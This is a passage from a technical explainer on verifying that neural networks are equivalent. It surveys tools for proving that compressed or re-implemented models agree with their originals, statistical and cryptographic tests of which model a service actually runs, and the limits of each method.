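On aircraft problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast as α,β-CROWN and over 7,000 times as fast as MILPEquiv. The comparison isn't entirely fair to α,β-CROWN, which is designed for graphics cards but ran here on a single processor thread. Comparing VeryDiff with and without the third zonotope avoids this problem. On MNIST, adding the zonotope raised the number of proofs about fifteenfold.

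NeuroDiff needed a separate comparison because its program also checks only one output. On that weaker property, VeryDiff proved 169 aircraft problems compared with NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 MNIST problems compared with NeuroDiff's 410.

### Why labels gain less

VeryDiff checks label equivalence by solving a linear program for each ordered pair of classes k and j. It searches for outputs where the first network ranks k highest while the second gives j a higher logit than k. The third zonotope limits how far apart the two networks' outputs can be. Teuber and colleagues expected it to help, but it made the label checks slower.

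The reason is that label equivalence allows no margin. Where the first network's top label leads by very little, even a tight bound allows that lead to disappear in the second network, as with logit-closeness. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification however it represents the difference. A pair such as f and 1.01f would be an exception, since the change in the lead shrinks in proportion to the lead, but compression rarely produces such a pair.

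The bounds would still be useful on parts of the domain where the first network scores one class well above the others, but the property being checked would have to exclude inputs whose top two scores are nearly tied.

### Agreement where the first network is confident

Teuber and colleagues propose such a property, which they call δ-Top-1 equivalence. For a threshold δ of at least ½, it requires

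argmax f(x) = argmax f′(x) for every x in I where f gives some class a probability of at least δ.

With δ = 0.9, for instance, the second network may give any label when the first network's confidence is below 90%. Only the first network's confidence matters, because the owner already trusts that network.

The probabilities come from softmax, whose exponentials a linear program can't contain. But if class i has a probability of at least δ, every other class j has at most 1 − δ, so pᵢ/pⱼ is at least δ/(1 − δ). In softmax, this ratio equals the exponential of the difference between the two logits. Therefore

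fᵢ − fⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)),

which is a linear condition on the logits. For δ = 0.9, class i has to lead by at least ln 9, or about 2.2, and for δ = 0.99 by about 4.6. VeryDiff only has to replace the required lead of 0 in its linear programs with this number. A proof of logit-closeness with ε = 1.09 would also be enough for δ = 0.9, since the lead is then more than 2ε.

The linear condition is exact for two classes but looser for more than two. With ten classes, a lead of 2.2 over each of the other nine guarantees a probability of only 50%. VeryDiff therefore requires the networks to agree on some inputs where the first network's confidence is only 50%, so it may fail to prove a true claim. The earlier approximation had 35 straight segments and didn't depend on δ. Teuber and colleagues prove that its worst-case error is always larger than that of the linear condition, whose error shrinks towards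 zero as δ approaches 1.

They tested the property on small networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks must respond very quickly, which makes pruning attractive. The domains were boxes spanning several inputs, with widths measured in standard deviations of the data, instead of neighbourhoods of single examples. VeryDiff proved 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the cases that both solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. This time the third zonotope helped too, making some checks with δ = 0.99 up to 677 times as fast.

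α,β-CROWN obtained a guarantee for only 10 of the networks. For 7 of them, VeryDiff proved agreement at a lower threshold. For the other 3, both tools reached only δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which requires a lead of about 16. Such a guarantee may cover hardly any inputs, and if the first network is never that confident, it covers none.

The meaning of δ also depends on how the first network assigns its probabilities. Multiplying all its logits by 10 doesn't change any label, but it moves many more inputs above the threshold and makes the property harder to prove for the same δ. The property places no limit on the second network's confidence. If the first network is 60% sure of one label and the second is 99% sure of another, the pair can still pass with δ = 0.9.

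### Two runs of one network

Similar methods can compare two runs of a single network on different inputs. Researchers call this relational verification, a term that also covers comparisons between networks. The usual example is global robustness, which requires that any two sufficiently similar inputs in the domain give similar outputs, or the same label. Both runs use the same weights, so the term with w′ − w disappears, but the difference at the input isn't zero.

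*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) extended VeryDiff to global robustness verification. The resulting tool, TwoSafe, handled a network with a single layer of 500 ReLU neurons and another with six layers of 50, with up to 561 inputs. Earlier global robustness checks had handled only up to 15 ReLU neurons.

Athavale and colleagues also relaxed an older definition, which doesn't allow a small input change to turn a confident label into any other label. They rule out a change of label only if both labels are confident, since a person may review the uncertain ones anyway. An equivalence check could use the same rule, which would suit the clinic from the mammogram example if a doctor reads every uncertain scan. But a compressed network that was never confident would then always pass, so its owner would also have to check how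 many cases it refers to the doctor.

Branch and bound splits a problem until approximate bounds settle every part. Verifiers for single networks often split on the sign of a neuron's input. SABRE, the tool in Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues' *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), instead splits on the sign of the difference d between two matching neurons' inputs. Once the sign of d is known, the sloping bounds become the lines 0 and d, the limits from the basic ReLU step.

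A single split of this kind directly improves the bound on the difference, while splitting only one of the two neurons may barely change it. SABRE uses estimates from a related optimisation problem to choose the pair whose split should tighten the final bound most. On 817 global robustness problems, covering aircraft networks, digits, small photographs and traffic signs, it solved more cases and took less time than versions that split individual neurons.

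Enough splits on individual ReLUs remove all the approximation, because each split makes its neuron exactly linear. Splits on d don't guarantee this, because the output difference can still be anything between 0 and d, so Fukuda and colleagues describe their method as incomplete. Applying it to two different networks would require adding the weight-change term to its bounds, after which the splits should work in the same way.

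### Errors from quantization

Quantization seems a good fit for differential verification because it preserves the network's structure and changes each weight only slightly. The main evidence comes from the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff experiments on 16-bit networks, but this compression is mild, since truncating to 16 bits normally changes a weight by less than 0.1%. If a neuron has 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and weights with an average magnitude of 0.05, its weighted sum can change by at most about 0.04.

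Suppose instead that the weights are 8-bit integers representing evenly spaced values from −1 to 1, about 0.008 apart. Rounding can then change each weight by up to 0.004 and the neuron's sum by up to 3.1, about 80 times as much. The actual figure would be smaller, since a verifier uses the actual rounded weights and errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Still, success at 16 bits doesn't show that the same tools would give useful bounds for the 8-bit mammogram classifiers.

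These experiments also truncated only the weights, while 8-bit networks usually round the activations too. The method can allow for this. If the second network rounds a neuron's output to the nearest multiple of some step size, the rounding changes the output by at most half a step. The output difference then lies in the interval between 0 and d, extended by half a step at each end. Very large values need separate treatment because 8-bit arithmetic cuts them off at a maximum.

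Replacing the activation function causes a similar error. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) study networks that run on encrypted data. The encryption scheme supports addition and multiplication but not ReLU, so engineers replace ReLU with a polynomial that is accurate only within a chosen range. They usually estimate this range from samples. By making small changes to ordinary images, Kern and colleagues pushed neurons out of the range and corrupted one photograph classifier's outputs for about 47% of the images tested.

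Their solution uses differential verification to bound every neuron's value and the final difference from the original network's output. The bounds on the values guarantee that no input leaves the range. The bound on the difference covers the error from the polynomials but not the additional noise from encryption. The method supports convolutional layers and GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. Fitting a separate polynomial to each neuron, instead of one per layer, reduced the error by a factor of at least 4.7.

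QEBVerif is a specialised tool for quantized networks, which Teuber and colleagues describe as sound and complete. They left it out of their comparison because it can't handle other kinds of networks. They also excluded the 16-bit networks, because existing equivalence tools, including NeuroDiff, come with no rigorous argument that their own floating-point errors can't invalidate a proof. The verifier's rounding errors need particular care when the weights differ by less than 0.1%. ReluDiff rounds its bounds outwards to keep them valid.

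### Structure, depth and inconclusive results

All these methods require a pairing between the two networks' neurons. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff require the same layers in both networks, though they can treat a pruned connection as one with weight 0. VeryDiff can pad a narrower layer with zeros, but both networks must have the same number of layers, which excludes many distilled networks. Even when the shapes match, pairing neurons by position can fail. If one network's hidden neurons are reordered without changing its output, the tool compares unrelated neurons and gets large differences. Separately trained networks have the same problem, because their neurons have no natural pairing.

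Even with a good pairing, the bounds loosen with depth. Suppose the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 3. A difference of up to 0.01 in one layer can then become 0.03 in the next and 2.43 after five layers. In real networks, positive and negative contributions may cancel, but interval bounds miss much of this cancellation. In the ReluDiff experiments, proofs became rare on the MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. That network is also the largest, so the results don't separate the effect of depth from that of size. Teuber and colleagues say that larger weight differences and accumulating ReLU errors may reduce their method's advantage over other verifiers.

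When the bounds are too loose, the check is inconclusive, but this doesn't mean the networks differ. With ε = 0.5, bounding the opening example's two neurons separately would fail to prove them close, although they never differ by more than 0.01. NeuroDiff reports only "verified" or "undetermined". ReluDiff and VeryDiff can also report a counterexample, but only after running both networks on it. SABRE's approximate analysis may return a pair of inputs that appears to violate the property only because the bounds are loose, so someone has to run the network on both inputs before trusting the result.

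Tools that are good at proving two networks' outputs are close aren't necessarily good at disproving it. On the MNIST pairs, VeryDiff found 62 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 110, probably because α,β-CROWN also runs dedicated attack methods. If VeryDiff's result is inconclusive, an engineer can try an attack tool on the same pair.

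## Checks used on large models

Most of the networks in the experiments so far had at most a few million weights, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions. The solvers and bounding methods described above are far too slow for models of that size, so engineers check narrower claims. They can prove that two programs do the same calculation with the same weights, prove a property of one small component, or estimate from samples how often two models disagree.

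### Two programs with the same weights

The developers of a language model usually supply a simple reference program, while a company that serves the model to customers runs a faster one. Both use the same weights, but they may group and order the operations quite differently. Implementation equivalence means that the two programs compute the same mathematical function. To prove it, a tool compares the programs' computation graphs, which list the operations and how they feed into each other. The tool uses rules of algebra to show that the two graphs match, without having to work out which neurons are active.

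The miniature network shows how this works. Suppose it were too large for one device, so that device A stores the first hidden neuron and device B the second. The outputs are

y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ + 2  
y₂ = −h₁ − 2h₂ + 2.

Device A computes h₁ and contributes (2h₁ + 2, −h₁ + 2). Device B computes h₂ and contributes (−h₂, −2h₂). Adding the two contributions gives the original outputs for any values of h₁ and h₂, so the proof works for every input and every activation function. The proof depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as adding the biases on only one device. If both devices added them, both outputs would be 2 too high.

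If the devices instead split one neuron's inputs between them, they would have to add their partial sums before applying ReLU, because ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3 but ReLU(3 − 2) = 1.

*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that compares programs from HuggingFace Transformers, a library of reference implementations, and vLLM, which is built for serving models quickly. Emerge stores both programs' computation graphs in an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. It first matches the inputs and weights, which one program may store with rows and columns swapped. When the same operation has equal inputs in both graphs, its results are also equal.

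Where the operations differ, Emerge runs both programs on sample inputs, looks for intermediate results with nearly the same values, and proposes a rule that would explain the match. For example, one program might split an array into blocks of 512 columns while the other splits it into three equal blocks. These operations agree only if the array has 1,536 columns, so the rule includes that condition. An SMT solver then tries to prove the rule for all values. The solver cannot analyze some operations, such as attention code that merges many steps into one, so Emerge relies on random tests for these.

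Emerge reported equivalence for five pairs of programs, taking from 11 seconds for a GPT-2 model with 70 million parameters to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion. These results aren't complete proofs, because the SMT solver proved 64 of the 86 rules used across the five models and the other 22 only passed random tests. Zhan and colleagues saw no wrong result from a tested rule, but they acknowledge that such a rule could be false. They haven't yet tried the tool on models with 200 billion parameters.

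Emerge detected 10 of the 13 known bugs it was tested on. Two of the missed bugs were in branches that the sample inputs never triggered, and the third concerned how the program loads its weights, which the graph doesn't include. Emerge also found eight new problems, which developers confirmed. In one case, vLLM lacked a scaling step that the first Qwen model applies to long texts, so tests on short texts could not have revealed the omission.

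Rounding makes correct programs produce slightly different values, so Emerge by default treats values as matching if they agree to within a tolerance of 0.01. According to the paper, it uses the same tolerance to compare weight matrices. Many weights in language models aren't much larger than 0.01, so a slightly altered copy might pass as the original. Anyone relying on the result should separately confirm that both programs load the same weights.

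### Training plans for thousands of processors

Training a large model means dividing the work among thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the plan for dividing it computes the same results as the original description of the model, which assumes a single device. For every array of numbers in the original, the plan must have parts that can be copied, added or joined to reproduce it.

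In one example, four GPUs share a matrix multiplication. GPUs 0 and 1 handle the upper half of the training examples, and GPUs 2 and 3 handle the lower half. GPU 2 computes the partial result r₂ and GPU 3 computes r₃, so the correct result for the lower half is r₂ + r₃. A communication step called all-reduce adds the two and gives both GPUs the sum. If a bug leaves this step out, GPU 3 continues with only r₃. If the step mistakenly includes all four GPUs, it computes r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + r₃, which mixes up the two halves. Neither mistake necessarily causes a crash, so training could continue for weeks with wrong numbers.

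TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols and uses Z3 to prove the required equations. To keep the formulas small, it cuts both graphs into matching stages, proves each stage separately, and shrinks the arrays. All entries of a matrix product follow the same formula, so a proof for tiny matrices can extend to huge ones, provided that each entry is still a sum of at least two terms, so that there is an addition to check. Lu and colleagues prove that this extension is valid for the main types of operation in language models.

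| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

The checks ran on one 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs in plans for the smallest Llama model, and TrainVerify caught each within a minute. TrainVerify also found three new kinds of faulty plan in nnScaler, the training software it works with. One kind split a text across several GPUs but restarted the numbering of word positions in each part.

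TrainVerify calculates with real numbers, so it raises no false alarm when a plan only changes the order in which numbers are added. In ordinary tests, by contrast, a missing all-reduce can look like rounding noise. But the proof doesn't show how large the rounding errors can get, and it doesn't cover the code that carries out each operation on the GPUs. Some plans take deliberate shortcuts, such as limiting which machines can process a given word. The user can tell TrainVerify to check the plan without the shortcut, but the proof then doesn't cover it.

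### From PyTorch to logic gates

A proof about a circuit can account for machine arithmetic exactly, but so far only on a much smaller scale. The tool in Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' *EquivFusion* (2026) translates programs and circuit designs into a common form, joins them in a miter and passes the result to a SAT or SMT solver. One test compared a PyTorch program for the dot product of two vectors, each containing two 8-bit integers, with a circuit made of logic gates. The solver proved that the two always give the same result when the output is 8 bits wide.

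With a 32-bit output, the check found a counterexample, which the paper attributes to how the circuit extends short numbers to longer ones. For example, 100 × 2 is 200 if a circuit extends the numbers before multiplying, but −56 if it multiplies in 8 bits and then extends the result. The last 8 bits are the same either way, so an 8-bit output can't reveal this mismatch.

The dot product has only 2³² possible inputs, about 4 billion, so a program could have checked them all. A dot product is the basic operation of a neural network layer, but proving one correct is still far from proving a whole network on a chip correct.

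### One component on a fixed list of prompts

In interpretability research, a "circuit" is a part of a neural network that carries out a particular task. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied one in a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. Given a text with an open quotation mark, the circuit has to choose between a single and a double closing mark. A short symbolic program defines the right choice, and the main check is whether the circuit agrees with it. This is label equivalence with two classes, on a domain of 1,280 fixed prompts.

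Somani first searched for a circuit inside the trained model. The best small candidate made the right choice on 511 of 512 new prompts, which isn't enough for a proof. On a similar task with brackets, only a circuit with all 144 of the model's attention heads was right every time.

Somani therefore built a circuit that a solver could handle. The model already used piecewise-linear activation and attention functions, and further training allowed its normalization layers to be removed. Somani then replaced attention heads with fixed programs that select words by their identity and position, and retrained only the connections of those heads. The final circuit has three links: from the word representations to the model's first feedforward block, from that block to one program head, and from that head to the logits of the two quotation marks.

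On all 1,280 prompts, the circuit provably makes the same choice as the symbolic program, and changes to irrelevant parts of the text don't affect that choice. Removing any one of the three links reverses the choice on 640 prompts. Running the prompts would be enough to check these three properties. The fourth property is that the choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's last internal vector changes by up to 0.01, which covers infinitely many cases.

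This property is simple to prove because each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector. If the correct mark leads another by 3, and the absolute differences between the two marks' weights add up to 150, then changing each number by less than 3/150 = 0.02 can't reverse their order. The smallest such limit for any prompt was 0.015. Checking all four properties with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers took 67 seconds.

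This does not prove that the original model closes quotation marks in the same way. The proof also leaves out every word except the two marks, and the solver found a short input outside the list on which the circuit fails. Even the modified model has at least one other mechanism for the task, since the full model still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with both program heads switched off.

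### What agreement on samples shows

One can compare two models of any size by running them on the same inputs. If they disagree on a fraction p of the inputs from some source, the probability of seeing no disagreement on n independently drawn inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about ln(20)/n, or roughly 3/n. So if 10,000 inputs produce no disagreement, the disagreement rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. If one of the 10,000 produces a disagreement, the limit rises to about 0.047%.

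The result holds only for inputs from the same source as the samples. If the mammograms all came from one hospital, it doesn't cover a clinic with a different scanner. The samples also have to be independent, so 100 images from each of 100 patients are much weaker evidence than one image from each of 10,000 patients.

This method is very unlikely to detect rare disagreements. Two networks that differ on one of the 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images would pass any test that anyone could run. Even showing that the disagreement rate is below one in a trillion would take about 3 trillion samples.

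### Testing which model a service runs

Customers of a language model service usually see only its answers. To save money, a provider might quietly substitute a quantized copy or a smaller model. A test for this has to compare distributions of answers rather than individual answers, because services normally choose words partly at random, so even the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

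Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. For two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions with the same token (a word or part of a word). If two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, and two from different sources match in 10, the test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. It should be close to 0 if both sources run the same model. To find out how large it can get by chance, they compute it repeatedly with both sets of answers drawn from the trusted copy.

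In simulations with 25 prompts, 10 answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantization or hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect a change only from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It usually detected further training on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than a dollar on each. The test flagged 11 of them. If all 31 had been faithful, a false-alarm rate of 5% would have produced only one or two flags.

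Passing such a test is weak evidence that the models are the same, especially if the provider substitutes another model only some of the time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), when 20% of the answers came from a substitute, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would have by chance. Failing the test isn't conclusive either. The same paper found large differences between copies of one model, even at a reputable provider, because they ran on different software.

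More recent methods address both problems. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) accept ordinary differences between honest providers and look for deviations beyond them. Their test stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 standard honest services tested. It detected the substitution of 10% of answers after a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents.

A provider might also recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) therefore computes a separate p-value for each question, which is the probability of a deviation at least as large as the one observed if the models are the same. It then combines the p-values in a way that gives very small ones a lot of weight. If one of 50 questions gives a p-value of 0.0001 and all the others give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, which is still clear evidence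 of a difference. But if the provider recognises every test question, the test can't detect the substitution.

Other tests check whether a service has changed over time. Some services report the probabilities of the tokens they choose from. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) average the logarithms of these probabilities over repeated requests for a single token. This method detected one step of additional training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

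*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the problem as determining whether a model's parameters have changed. Comparing outputs can reveal a change but can't rule one out, because models with different parameters can compute the same function.

### Proving which model produced an answer

Cryptographic proofs of inference show that a stated model produced a particular output from a particular input. They don't compare the model with any other, so they don't show that a compressed network is equivalent to its original. An equivalence proof could first establish that the clinic's smaller classifier is acceptable, and a proof of inference could then show that a remote server used that classifier on a given scan.

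The main obstacle to full cryptographic proofs is the computation they require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more. One system, zkLLM, takes about 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a model with up to 13 billion parameters.

A much faster proposal is to check only a random part of the calculation. The server first commits to the values of all neurons, so that it can't change them later. The client then picks one output at random and recomputes it from the values that feed into it. It picks one of those values, recomputes it in the same way, and continues back to the input. Producing a proof this way takes milliseconds.

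Suppose a server should run the original miniature network but runs the version whose second output bias is 3.9 instead of 2. For the input (0.5, 0), the server reports the outputs 0.5 and 0.9. The client computes −1 and detects the change if it starts from the second output, but finds every value correct if it starts from the first. A single check misses the change half the time, but the probability that ten independent checks all miss it is about 0.1%.

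Checking isolated neurons worked badly in the experiments because two models' values often differed only in the later layers. Checking complete paths caught every substitution of a very different model in tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B. Anchuri and colleagues claim only that the method protects against models whose behaviour differs substantially from the intended one, so the guarantee may not cover a well-made compressed copy with nearly the same outputs as the original.
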